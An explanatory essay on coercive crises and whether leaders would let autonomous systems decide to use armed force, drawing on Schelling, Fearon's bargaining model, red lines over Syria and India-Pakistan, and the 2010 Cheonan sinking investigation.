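# Human control over the decision to use armed force in a coercive crisis

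## Coercion short of war and who decides on force

A coercive crisis is a dispute in which two states threaten, and sometimes hurt, each other to get their way while both try to avoid a full war. The standard example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Soviet Union had placed missiles in Cuba, the United States put a naval cordon around the island and demanded their removal, and for some days neither government knew what the other would do next. In such a crisis, armed force is mostly a means of persuasion. Political leaders and their commanders have traditionally decided when to move from threatening force to using it. Software can now propose courses of action, and some weapons can pick a target and fire without human approval, so whether leaders would let a machine make that decision is now a practical question. Most of the relevant theory predates this technology and concerns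 people bargaining under threat.

### Coercion, deterrence and compellence

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two things that military force can do. It can take or hold something against resistance, which he called brute force, and it can hurt. Hurting an enemy gains nothing directly and is useful only if the prospect of more pain changes what the enemy chooses to do. Coercion is the use of threats or limited force to change that choice, without taking the object of the dispute by brute force. Schelling gave the example of unarmed combat, where a blow can disable a man, but it is easier to get him to jail with a hold that hurts until he walks there himself.

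For coercion to work, the opponent has to understand which behaviour will bring the pain and which will avert it, and has to be able to comply. The two sides' interests cannot be wholly opposed, or there would be no bargain to find. There must also be somebody on the other side who can be frightened. Schelling observed that a driver who noses into an intersection is counting on the other driver to see him, to value his own car and to be in control of it. The tactic fails against an unmanned vehicle. Coercion therefore needs someone on the receiving end who can choose how to respond. In the 1960s, Schelling had little reason to ask whether it also needs such a person on the sending end.

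Coercion can be deterrence, which aims to prevent an act, or compellence, a term Schelling adopted in *The Art of Commitment*, which aims to make an opponent act or stop acting. A state that deters makes a threat, usually tied to a red line (an act it will answer with force or another serious penalty), and then waits, indefinitely if the threat works. A state that compels must start something and keep it up until the opponent gives way. It therefore needs a deadline, which is hard to set because the opponent must have enough time to comply but not so much that it can ignore the demand. The demand is also harder to state, since "go back" doesn't specify how far, whereas "stop where you are" is clear.

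The Cuban missile crisis shows how quickly deterrence can turn into compellence. The United States had warned against putting missiles on the island, and the warning failed. Schelling noted that by the time President Kennedy resolved to resist, he could no longer deter. The missiles could stay where they were, so the next overt act was up to Kennedy. The naval quarantine returned part of the choice to the Soviet government, which then had about forty-eight hours to tell its ships whether to seek a collision. The difference between deterrence and compellence matters a good deal for who decides on force. A government could conceivably write down a deterrent threat in advance, as a condition and a response. A compellent campaign is much harder to write down, because someone has to judge partial compliance, revise the demand if events overtake it, and call a halt.

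Schelling granted that the distinction between deterrence and compellence may dissolve once fighting starts. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, writes that deterrence upholds the status quo while compellence tries to change it, but she adds that this distinction reflects a Western way of thinking. According to scholarship she cites, Russian strategists treat deterrence as a continuum that runs through both peace and war. Two governments in the same crisis may therefore disagree about which kind of threat is being made.

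### Why a deal usually exists, and why states miss it

Crisis bargaining is the exchange of demands, threats, concessions and limited moves between states that could go to war but would prefer not to. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why this bargaining ever fails. War is costly for both sides, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting, and saying that each side expected to gain does not fully explain why they fought.

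In his model, the stake is worth 1, and a settlement gives a share x to state A and 1 − x to state B. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war itself takes cA from A and cB from B, measured in the same units as the stake. Both sides are neutral toward risk. War is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A does better settling than fighting if x is above p − cA, and B does better settling if x is below p + cB. The values of x between those two limits are the bargaining range.

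Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the losses from fighting would be 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B. War is then worth 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 to A and 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.50 and 0.75. If they settle at 0.60, A is 0.10 better off than if they fought, and B is 0.15 better off. The range is 0.25 wide, the sum of the two losses, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

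Fearon's result rests on three assumptions that he considered not very demanding: there is a true probability of victory, leaders do not enjoy gambling with their state's survival, and the stake can be divided. He allowed that an indivisible stake could cause a war, but doubted that many disputes involve one, since states can add money or link issues. Powell (2006) went further, finding that the bargaining range remains even when the stake is indivisible. That leaves two main reasons for bargaining to fail.

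One is private information, meaning that leaders know things about their own strength and willingness to fight that the other side does not. In the same example, suppose A cannot tell whether war would cost B 0.15 or only 0.05. At the lower cost, B would fight rather than let A have more than 0.65. A can demand 0.65 and be sure of peace, or demand 0.75 and risk a war. If A thinks the chance of facing the lower-cost B is below 0.4, the larger demand gives A more on average, and a rational A will risk war.

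A cannot find out whether B is tough by asking, because B would claim to be tough in either case, and A knows this. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning made little impression in Berlin, where Secretary of State Jagow had already predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg. Estimates of strength go wrong in the same way. Before the war of 1904 Russian leaders thought victory over Japan almost certain, while Japan's chief of staff gave his own side a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had the better intelligence, but it could hardly have shown the Russians why they were mistaken without revealing how it planned to fight.

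To be believed, a state has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops or publicly staking its leaders' reputation. Fearon concludes that such signals often work because they create a real danger of war. A mobilisation in a crisis is partly a signal that the other government has to interpret.

Commitment problems are the other reason. Both sides may know everything relevant and still be unable to trust each other to keep the deal. Suppose, with the same costs, that A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first but only 0.45 if B did. A needs a share above 0.65 to refrain from attacking, and B will refrain only if A gets less than 0.60, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubted that this happens often in so pure a form. He thought that leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914, and that a first-strike advantage more plausibly narrows the range of deals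 both sides would accept and makes every other difficulty worse. He gave more weight to preventive war, in which a declining state fights now because its rival cannot credibly promise to be moderate once it has grown stronger. Powell traces a whole class of commitment problems to large, rapid shifts in power.

Fearon treats each state as a single, rational decision-maker. That simplification is reasonable for explaining war, but it leaves out who inside the state decides, which is the question here.

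### Three decisions that go by one name

"The decision to use force" can mean at least three things. The resort to force is the decision whether to use armed force against another state at all. Standing permission is what leaders allow commanders to do without asking again. Leaders grant it through rules of engagement (standing orders on when and how forces may use force) or through pre-delegation (authority granted before a crisis and triggered by stated conditions). An engagement is the use of force by a weapon or unit against a particular target.

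International security scholars Toni Erskine and Steven Miller argue strongly that the resort to force should be considered separately from targeting. In *Computer says, “war”* (2026), they complain that scholars and policymakers have focused almost entirely on machines on the battlefield and neglected machines in the war-room. Different law also applies, with the United Nations Charter governing the resort to force and international humanitarian law governing how forces fight.

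People often confuse autonomous weapon systems with decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) explains that something in the environment triggers the weapon, so its user neither knows nor chooses the exact target, time or place. A decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends action and leaves a person to accept or reject the result. Armed forces already use such software in operations. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reports that the American military used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through a data platform called the Maven Smart System in the Iran war. Lonergan counts delegating decisions to AI agents as a form of decision support, but delegation is better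 treated separately because it does not leave a person free to refuse, as advice does.

People usually describe human involvement in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person initiates it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody is in a position to intervene. These terms are mostly applied to weapons, but they also fit the other decisions.

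| Decision | Who normally holds it | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resort to force | Head of state or government, with cabinet and in some states the legislature | Leaders decide, perhaps after reading a machine's advice | A system begins a response that leaders can cancel | A system attacks when its conditions occur |
| Standing permission | Leaders and defence ministers grant it; senior commanders pass it down | People write and amend the orders | A system loosens or tightens the orders and commanders can reverse it | A system changes the orders as the crisis develops |
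| Engagement | Unit commander, pilot or weapon operator | A person approves each target | The weapon selects and fires; an operator can stop it | The weapon selects and fires; nobody can stop it |

A government can keep different degrees of human control over different decisions. It might give a patrol drone wide freedom over engagements while the prime minister keeps the decision to resort to force. But in a crisis these decisions are not separate, because if no shots have yet been fired, a single engagement may itself be the resort to force, whatever the operator intended. Erskine and Miller give the examples of autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles whose encounters escalate unintentionally, and of automatic responses to a cyberattack. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, built five scenarios of a crisis between the United States and an adversary because he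 thought scholars had largely overlooked the strategic effects of autonomous weapons.

### What the claim says

The claim examined here is that in a coercive crisis short of full war, political leaders and commanders would be unlikely to let an autonomous system decide whether to use force against the other state, because someone must judge whether a red line has been crossed and what should follow if it has.

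The claim that leaders are unlikely to let machines decide to use force is a forecast of what leaders will do, not a judgement about what they should do, and it allows for exceptions. It covers decisions to begin or escalate the use of force, including standing permission for a machine to do either. A leader who approves an automatic response months in advance counts here as delegating the decision, because no person judges the event that triggers it. A single engagement counts only if it begins or escalates the use of force. The claim does not cover missile defence or combat once war has begun, and it does not rule out machine advice that a person can refuse.

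Some researchers expect machines to become much more involved in these decisions. The Australian National University's policy report *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) lists the displacement of human judgement among the complications it anticipates. Erskine and Miller call a more direct role for AI in deciding on war "imminent and inevitable", though they admit that the prediction is speculative. Much of what they foresee is advice to human leaders, which is compatible with the claim, but they also foresee automated self-defence, which could contradict it. They find very little inclination anywhere to automate the use of nuclear weapons. This is limited support for the claim, because nuclear use is the extreme case, and a government that refuses to automate a nuclear launch might still automate its response to a drone over its waters.

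The forecast that leaders will keep the decision to use force could be right even if the reason given for it, the need to judge red lines, is wrong. Leaders might keep the decision because the law requires it, because they distrust the software, or because they like holding power. Evidence that they keep it would not by itself show why.

The clearest evidence against the forecast would be an order, issued before or during a crisis, for a system to attack another state's forces or territory once its sensors report a listed event, without a further human decision. One such order for a remote contingency would weaken the forecast, and the forecast would be false if several states adopted such orders as part of their ordinary crisis posture. A battery that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would not count, nor would a drone that chooses its own targets in a war already under way. A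 minister who approves a strike with no time or basis to refuse it is a harder case, because the human decision is only a formality. Governments deliberate about these matters in secret, so the absence of a known order is weaker evidence than the discovery of one would be.

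## What a red line is

A red line marks an act that a state has threatened to punish. How much judgement it takes to apply one depends on what the line specifies. Few governments specify all five parts of a complete line: the forbidden act, the place or object protected, how serious a violation must be to trigger a penalty, the response, and the audience.

President Kennedy's warning of 4 September 1962 is an example. Six weeks before he learned of the missiles in Cuba, Kennedy said he had no evidence of an organised Soviet-bloc combat force on the island, of offensive ground-to-ground missiles, or of "other significant offensive capability", and that if this changed "the gravest issues would arise". The act was the stationing of such forces, and the place was Cuba. The words "offensive" and "significant" set the threshold, but Kennedy left the response almost entirely unspecified. His audience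 included the Soviet government, to whose foreign minister he read the statement aloud in October, and American voters, who were about to elect a Congress. The Soviet Union stationed some 41,000 troops in Cuba along with the missiles. Kennedy's warning covered both, but he risked war over the missiles and never used force over the troops. This was partly because American intelligence badly undercounted the troops, but nobody could have worked out from the text alone which of the two he would fight over.

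A red line can also be divided into a situational threshold, a demand, a threat and a justification. *Assessing Red Lines in the US-China-Taiwan Trilateral Relationship*, a Stanford thesis, uses this division and suggests that a line's strength depends heavily on having all four. The justification can help make the threat credible. According to *Crossing the Red Line*, an article in the Yale Journal of International Affairs, an opponent may discount a threat if carrying it out would break international law, because the punishing state would find it harder to win cooperation later and could itself be condemned.

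The political scientists Altman and Miller, writing about efforts to stop countries from building nuclear weapons, describe a red line as a limit beyond which the other side must risk punishment. "Risk" is the right word because crossing a line makes a penalty more likely, but someone still has to impose it. Nigel Gould-Davies, an analyst of Russian foreign policy, argues that Russia has no red lines, only a range of options at each moment and a view of their relative risks. His argument is a polemical one about a single government, and it understates how much abandoning a public promise can harm a leader. But it fits the Cuban crisis, when the Soviet position shifted within days.

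### Four things that resemble a red line

A vital interest is something a state would fight for whether or not it has said so. Schelling remarked that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined he had spent the previous night checking whether it was worth it. Governments hardly need to draw a red line around their homeland, so they announce lines mainly for things that others might doubt they would defend. Schelling conceded that many territories are not worth a war.

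An ultimatum demands that an opponent do something by a deadline, such as the forty-eight hours that Austria-Hungary gave Serbia in July 1914. A red line is usually meant to deter, so it needs no deadline and can stand for decades.

A tripwire force is a small body of troops posted where an attacker would have to fight them. The Western garrison in Berlin during the Cold War could not have held the city. Schelling explained bluntly that the soldiers were there because they could die, and in a way that would not let the matter end there. A government would still have to choose its reply after the soldiers died, so a tripwire is not automatic, despite its name.

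Rules of engagement bind a state's own forces, and governments usually keep them secret. The rules may permit a captain to fire in response to an act that no leader has declared a red line, or require him to hold fire when the opponent has just crossed one.

### Precise lines and vague ones

A government that says exactly what it will punish also reveals what it will tolerate. If it forbids a rival to enrich uranium above 20 percent, the rival learns that 19 percent is safe. A vaguer ban on "moving towards a weapon" gives no such assurance, and it lets the government hold back in a doubtful case without breaking its word. But a rival may misjudge where a vague line runs, and even one that wants to comply may not know how.

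Schelling thought that some boundaries avoid this dilemma because they are conspicuous. Such a boundary can be precise without looking arbitrary. Both sides can expect each other to stop at a river, a coastline or a recognised border, even if they have never discussed it. Certain differences in kind, such as the difference between nuclear and conventional explosives, work the same way. He gave the example of the restraint over poison gas in the Second World War. "No gas" is a simple rule, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances. Much of what governments want to forbid, however, has no such boundary near it.

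Governments can also be clear about the act and vague about the response. Under the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on a member triggers the commitment, but each ally need only take such action as it "deems necessary". The opponent knows how to comply, and the allies can adapt their response to the circumstances. Vagueness about the act does more harm. In 1961 the Western powers had a firm commitment to West Berlin, but nobody had settled whether it obliged them to resist a wall across the city. They interpreted the commitment leniently and did not resist the wall, as Schelling supposed the Soviets had probably expected.

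Opponents learn about each other's red lines partly by watching each other's moves during a crisis. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025), who study how crises turn violent, treat the opening moves as signals of where each side's lines lie. They find some indication that the early stages are the most volatile because the parties do not yet understand each other clearly. Stating the lines at the outset would be of limited help, because an adversary can ignore them. Altman and Powers (2022) make this point in *When Redlines Fail*, though they do not think the United States should stop declaring red lines.

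A precise line may also measure the wrong thing. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, criticises the United States and its allies for focusing on a line between acceptable and unacceptable nuclear activity in Iran. He thinks they preferred tangible indicators, as American strategists had when they counted Soviet warheads, and paid too little attention to the goals that gave those indicators their meaning. Lonergan raises a related problem with threats to stop a rival from developing very advanced AI. They assume that the rival either has the capability or lacks it, and that outsiders could tell when it had crossed the threshold.

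### Gains made just short of the line

Schelling joked that a child must have invented salami tactics, the practice of taking something in slices too thin to provoke a reaction. A child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank and puts his feet in. If nobody objects, he stands up and then starts to wade. Each step differs so little from the last that his parents never find the right moment to enforce the rule.

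Between states, each slice is usually a fait accompli, a gain that one side takes unilaterally, leaving the other to accept the loss or escalate to reverse it. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) defines the tactic as a series of limited faits accomplis by which a state expands while avoiding a major war. Maass modelled the decision to begin such a series and found five conditions that make it more attractive: retaliating would hurt the victim, the victim is unlikely to reverse the gain, the gain is easy to take, the expanding state can calm fears that it will take more, and there is more to take. Drawing a sharper red line doesn't directly change any of these conditions. At most, it makes the victim's threat to retaliate more credible, and only for gains large enough to cross the line.

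Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, proposed that in a crisis a challenger looks for things it can take without firing on anyone, while its adversary sets red lines to stop it. Political scientists had mostly explained crises as contests of resolve, in which each side tries to convince the other that it is willing to fight. One of Altman's cases is the Berlin blockade of 1948–49. The Soviet Union closed the roads and railways into the western sectors without attacking the Western garrisons, and the Western powers could have prevented this only by firing first. They supplied the city by air instead, and the Soviets could not have stopped the aircraft without shooting at them.

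Altman also collected every case since 1918 in which a state seized territory by fait accompli. States gained territory this way far more often than by threatening a rival until it handed land over. Two-thirds of the seizures targeted a grey area, meaning either an island lying awkwardly between the core territories of two states or a stretch of border whose position was unclear. He concludes that grey areas make a fait accompli likelier to succeed without a war, and so make states likelier to attempt one. The proportion alone does not prove this, because that would also require knowing how many grey areas states left alone. But clear borders are presumably far more common than unclear ones, so two-thirds is a striking share. Land is also an unusually simple object to protect, and a red line against cyberattacks or support for insurgents would be more ambiguous than any border.

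In a briefing published by the research company NSI (2018), Altman advised that clear declarations are "no panacea" against faits accomplis and that tripwire forces are often a better tool. He thought the most likely path to war with Russia or China was a miscalculated fait accompli by that country. He also warned that posting a tripwire force can be a provocation, and even a fait accompli itself.

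### Syria, 2012–13

On 20 August 2012 President Obama told reporters that starting to see "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" in Syria's civil war would be a red line for the United States and would change his "calculus". *Red Lines for War* (2015) presents the remark as an attempt to show President Assad that American resolve was genuine. Falk's *Rethinking 'Red Lines'* (2013) mentions widespread press reports that Obama had been answering a question and had not fully appreciated the consequences.

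Whatever he intended, Obama had moved the line from any use of gas to an unspecified amount, "a whole bunch". "Moving around" could have covered a convoy taking the weapons to safer storage. He addressed the warning to "other players on the ground" as well as to Assad, so it was unclear whether the United States would punish Assad if a rebel group used the weapons. He also did not say what the response would be. Falk wrote in May 2013 that people widely took the threat to mean either air strikes or major direct military assistance to the rebels, which are very different actions.

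Obama's red line was "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons being moved or used, so the quantity mattered. In June 2013 the White House announced that Assad's forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people. Obama promised the rebels military support but ordered no strikes. On 21 August, rockets carrying sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The American government put the dead at 1,429, though other counts were lower. This attack was clearly large enough to cross the red line. Obama prepared air strikes, which the British parliament voted against joining. On 31 August he announced that he had decided to attack but would first ask Congress for approval. Congress had not voted when Russia proposed in September that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty banning them and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals,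 the last of which left the country in June 2014.

Critics say the episode wrecked American credibility. In March 2014, after Russian troops had taken control of Crimea, Senator John McCain blamed Obama's "feckless" foreign policy, and one of Obama's former national security advisers later called his Syria decisions a colossal mistake. Many political scientists doubt that credibility works this way. They argue that leaders judge a threat more by the power and interests at stake in the current dispute than by what the threatener did somewhere else. Crimea is poor evidence either way, because Russia cared far more about Ukraine than the United States did and might have acted regardless.

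Obama's defenders add that a violator has most reason to fear punishment just after the violation, and that a government which moves quickly can get a concession in return for holding back. The removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals was a substantial concession, and air strikes would probably have destroyed less. But the removal was incomplete, since Syrian forces used sarin again in April 2017. On balance, the threat still had value in September 2013, even though Obama had not carried it out, because Assad and his Russian allies could not be sure that he wouldn't.

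### India and Pakistan after May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called for a neutral investigation. On 7 May India struck what it described as terrorist sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and the two countries fought with aircraft, missiles and drones until a ceasefire on 10 May. That day Indian officials told reporters India would treat any future act of terrorism as an act of war. Two days later Prime Minister Modi said India would answer any terrorist attack on its own terms and would not distinguish between the planners of terrorism and a government that sponsored them.

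Altman's account of crises fits the rivalry between India and Pakistan badly because it assumes that states are reluctant to fire first. *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics*, a review of his work in South Asian Voices, argues that neither country avoids using force when it sees an opportunity. The fighting in 2025 supports this objection. India's red line therefore has to work without the usual reluctance to move from manoeuvring to shooting.

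India's red line against "any act of terrorism" has an unstated condition, that Pakistan is behind the attack. India has long suffered attacks by domestic insurgents, and its officials cannot have meant that each of these would start a war with Pakistan. Footage of an explosion doesn't show who sponsored it. Intelligence about a sponsor tends to arrive slowly and in fragments, and a government has some latitude over how much of it to accept and when to announce a conclusion.

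India soon had a chance to use that latitude. On 10 November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than ten people. Two days later the cabinet called it a terrorist incident and attributed it to "anti-national forces", without naming a foreign state. Read literally, the officials' words in May would have made the bombing an act of war, but the cabinet did not treat it as one.

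### A line written for a machine

Suppose a government wrote its red line as a rule that software could execute without human approval, such as "if these sensors report this event, launch that response." Someone would first have to define everything the leaders had left vague.

| Part of the line | Obama on Syria, 2012 | India, May 2025 | What a programmer would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Moving or using chemical weapons | Terrorism | Which substances, movements and attacks count |
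| Place or object | Syria; whom the line protects is unstated | India | Whether disputed territory and citizens abroad count |
| Threshold | "A whole bunch" | Any attack | A quantity or a number of dead |
| Response | A changed "calculus" | A reply on India's own terms | Targets, weapons and a point at which to stop |
| Audience | Assad's government and "other players" | Pakistan's government, armed groups and the Indian public | Whose acts count, and what proves authorship |

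An opponent could then look for the threshold without stealing the code. It could send one drone, then three, then bring them closer, and note what drew a response. A fixed condition is vulnerable to salami tactics because software that does not respond to the first small intrusion will not respond to the tenth, unless its designers programmed it to count them. But a human government can lose patience at a point neither side could have predicted.

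The state would also lose the power to choose how to interpret its red line after the event. If Obama's line had been "any sarin", American missiles would have been launched in response to the small attacks that he answered with aid to the rebels. If it had been "a thousand dead", they would have been launched soon after Ghouta, before Russia made its proposal. A language model could apply a looser standard such as "significant", but then the model would choose the interpretation. Some strategists regard losing the choice as an advantage, since a government's threat is easier to believe when it can't back down.

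One reply is that the condition need not be public, or even fixed. Suppose an opponent values each kilometre of a disputed ten-kilometre strip at 1, would keep any ground it took even if punished, and would lose 15 from retaliation. If it knows that the trigger lies at six kilometres, it takes six and stops. If it knows only that the trigger is equally likely to lie anywhere in the strip, an advance of four kilometres gains it 4 but carries a 40 percent chance of losing 15, an average loss from retaliation of 6. Every other advance also loses more than it gains on average, so the opponent does best to stay out. Secrecy would not be enough if retaliation took only 8 from the opponent, because the average loss from the same advance would be 3.2, making it worthwhile.

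So a hidden condition can avoid the first loss if the penalty is heavy and the opponent believes that the system exists. The government would have to draw a new trigger point for each crisis, because the opponent would gradually learn which distances were safe if the point never changed. The government would also have to accept whatever point was drawn. In this example, one draw in ten puts the trigger within the first kilometre, where a lost patrol could set off the retaliation before any minister could judge the crossing a mistake.

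## How a government judges that a red line has been crossed

A government's first news of a possible crossing is usually incomplete, such as a report that a warship has stopped answering its radio or that an aircraft has dropped off the radar. Before the government decides whether to use force, someone has to work out what happened, who did it, and whether the opposing state's leaders ordered it. Someone must then judge whether the act fell within the red line as the opponent understood it, whether force would be lawful, and which response would serve the government's aim.

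These six questions have a logical order, because a mistake about who did it makes every later answer unreliable. Governments seldom follow that order strictly, and planners may be choosing targets while investigators are still collecting wreckage. The times below are approximate, and one missing piece of evidence can lengthen any of them.

| Question | Who usually answers it | Main evidence | Typical time |
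|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The unit on the scene, then technical investigators | Radar, sonar, video, wreckage, survivors | Minutes for a first report, weeks for a disputed cause |
| Who did it? | Intelligence agencies | Weapon fragments, launch points, movements of forces, intercepts | Minutes to months |
| Did leaders order it? | Intelligence analysts, diplomats and the leaders they advise | Intercepted orders, signs of preparation, later conduct | Days, and sometimes never |
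| Did it fall within the line? | Political leaders and the foreign ministry | Warnings given and the opponent's replies | Hours |
| Is force lawful? | Government lawyers | The facts so far, treaties, precedent | Hours in government, years in court |
| Which response? | Head of government with military and diplomatic advisers | Strike options, casualty estimates, guesses about the reply | Hours to weeks |

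### Establishing the facts

The people nearest an event have to interpret it first, often with very little information. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The submarine, which carried nuclear torpedoes, had been out of touch with its commanders for two days. The temperature inside had reached 45 degrees, and the crew thought the Americans were trying to kill them. Leys recounts that the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to consent to a launch because he did not believe the submarine was under attack. Everyone involved knew about the explosions, but the officers had to decide whether they were a signal or an attack, and they could not tell from the noise alone.

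Radar can often trace a missile back to its launcher, but a mine, torpedo or cyberattack usually doesn't reveal who used it. In those cases, analysts compare fragments with known weapons, check which forces were within reach, and rule out alternatives. A weapon that several countries own, a planted clue, or their own expectation of a familiar culprit can mislead them. The best evidence may also come from an informant or a broken code that the government has to keep secret, so it can be sure who was responsible but unable to prove it publicly.

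Finding out whether anyone in authority gave the order is usually harder still. Wreckage can show who made a weapon but not who decided to use it. Analysts look for intercepted messages and signs of preparation, and they watch what the other government does next, such as punishing the officer responsible or giving him a medal. The right response depends on the answer. Retaliation may change the mind of a leader who ordered an attack. But a leader whose subordinates acted without permission, as Soviet officers did when they shot down an American U-2 over Cuba in 1962, needs to regain control of his forces, and retaliation is a poor way to help him do that.

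A government can misjudge whether an attack was deliberate. An article in The Forge, an Australian military journal, warns that people in a tense situation tend to take errors for deliberate acts, as Iranian leaders did when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988. A government can also make the opposite mistake, because a state that attacked on purpose has a reason to call it an accident and a victim that does not want to fight has a reason to accept that excuse.

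### The line, the law and the response

A threat can deter only the acts that the opponent believes it covers. If an opponent crosses a line without knowing it is there, the crossing does not show that the opponent had stopped believing the threat, though punishment may teach it where the line is. Diplomats can reconstruct what the opponent probably understood from the warnings it received and how it answered them. Leaders often misjudge this because they rely on what they intended, which the opponent never saw. They can also change what the line covers after the event, which is easy when the wording is loose, as Obama's was on Syria.

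The legal test is more definite. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bans the threat or use of force between states, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state claiming that right has to show that it suffered an armed attack and that its use of force was necessary and proportionate.

The International Court of Justice has held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. Just Security's *Iran’s Shifting Views on Self-Defense and ‘Intraterritorial’ Force*, by the international lawyers Ingber and Haque, explains that this deliberately leaves some uses of force outside the right of self-defence. A state that suffers a minor use of force must respond by other means, so that small incidents do not grow into wars. Many governments accept this limit, but the United States has long held that the right of self-defence potentially applies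 against any illegal use of force. Lawyers for two governments can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a strike would be lawful.

Necessity creates a deeper problem for red lines because a red line is usually a promise to punish something after it has happened. Self-defence allows a state to stop an attack, but the law forbids forcible reprisals once the attack is over. Governments get round this by arguing that their response will prevent the next attack, which is sometimes true and always hard to disprove. If no attack has yet begun, a common standard permits force only when the need is instant and overwhelming and leaves no time to deliberate. This standard comes from the Caroline dispute between Britain and the United States in the 1830s and 1840s.

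Lawyers also measure proportionality in two ways. On one view, a state may use only as much force as it needs to end the attack. On the other, its response must not be excessive compared with the original attack. Iran relied on each view at a different stage of the same case before the International Court of Justice.

Legal advice can matter a good deal inside a government. Leys notes that military lawyers help write rules of engagement and take part in real-time targeting decisions, so a professional force may hold back a weapon if they doubt its use is lawful. The public justification tends to come later. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025. Five days later it reported the strikes as collective self-defence in a notice that the United Nations published as *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025).

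Courts take even longer to reach a judgment. In April 1988 a mine nearly sank an American frigate in the Persian Gulf. Divers found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched Iranian stock, and four days after the explosion American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms. In 2003, fifteen years after the attack, the International Court of Justice found the evidence suggestive but not conclusive and rejected the American claim of self-defence.

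A strike can be lawful and still be a mistake. To choose a response, leaders have to know what they want it to achieve, such as preventing a repetition, winning a concession, reassuring an ally or satisfying voters. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) discusses two principles from the ethics of war: a state should not start a war it has little prospect of winning, and it should avoid a limited strike that is likely to lead to open war. Renic argues that nobody can estimate the chance of success without first deciding what would count as success. For Ukraine it might mean recovering Crimea, recovering only the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. In Libya in 2011, nobody doubted that NATO would win militarily, yet the country fell apart afterwards. A more accurate forecast of the fighting would have made little difference,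 because the intervening governments had paid too little attention to what would happen after it.

### The Cheonan, 2010

At 21:22 on 26 March 2010 an explosion split the South Korean corvette Cheonan near Baengnyeong Island, close to the disputed sea boundary with North Korea. Forty-six sailors died. The United Nations Command, which oversees the Korean armistice, later held its own inquiry. The American ambassador to the UN sent its report to the Security Council with *Letter dated 23 July 2010 from the Permanent Representative* (Rice, 2010). The report gives an unusually precise account of how the South Koreans answered each question, including one very bad answer on the first night.

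Another corvette, the Sokcho, reached the scene at 22:55 and picked up a radar contact moving at 42 knots. The captain recommended opening fire and the fleet commander gave the order. The Sokcho fired two warning shots, then 133 rounds at the contact over four and a half minutes. The contact turned out to be birds. Two levels of human approval had not prevented the error. If the contact had been a North Korean patrol boat whose crew knew nothing about the sinking, South Korea might have started a battle.

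The formal investigation was much slower. By 31 March South Korea had set up a group that came to include about 70 experts, a third of them from abroad. They considered fifteen possible causes, including metal fatigue, a collision, running aground and an explosion in the ship's own magazine. They ruled out all but two, a moored mine and a torpedo detonating beneath the keel. The difference mattered because a mine might have been lying there for years. Salvage crews raised the stern on 15 April and the bow on 24 April. On 15 May trawlers with a special net brought up propellers, a motor and a steering section. These parts matched drawings that North Korea had given to foreign buyers of its torpedoes. Intelligence agencies had also established that several small North Korean submarines left port two or three days before the sinking and returned two or three days after.

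On 20 May, 55 days after the sinking, the investigators announced that a North Korean submarine had torpedoed the ship. If South Korea had needed an answer in the first seven weeks, it would have had to rely on a strong suspicion, without the torpedo as evidence.

North Korea denied responsibility, asked to send its own inspectors and demanded evidence that left "no shred of doubt". *Rush to Judgment*, an article in the Asia-Pacific Journal, argued that the South Korean report contained inconsistencies and called for a new team to restart the investigation. The United Nations Command had required "clear and convincing" evidence, meaning that no serious doubt should remain, and its investigators decided that the case met the higher standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. But no standard would have satisfied North Korea, so the South Korean government had to decide for itself when it had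 enough evidence.

The Command's team also called the attack "deliberate and premeditated". The supporting facts identify the weapon and the probable submarine, but not who gave the order. A submarine that leaves port with a support ship days before an attack is presumably on a planned mission, and an unauthorised attack seems unlikely in a state as centralised as North Korea. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on a view of the regime rather than on the torpedo parts.

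The remaining questions were easier. Torpedoing a warship was obviously forbidden even without a declared red line, and the armistice already banned it. On most readings, the sinking was also grave enough to count as an armed attack. But while the long inquiry strengthened the factual case, it weakened the legal case for force, because by 20 May the attack had been over for eight weeks and a strike would have looked very much like a reprisal. On 24 May President Lee Myung-bak cut most trade with the North and closed South Korean waters to its ships, but he did not order a strike. His government took the matter to the Security Council.

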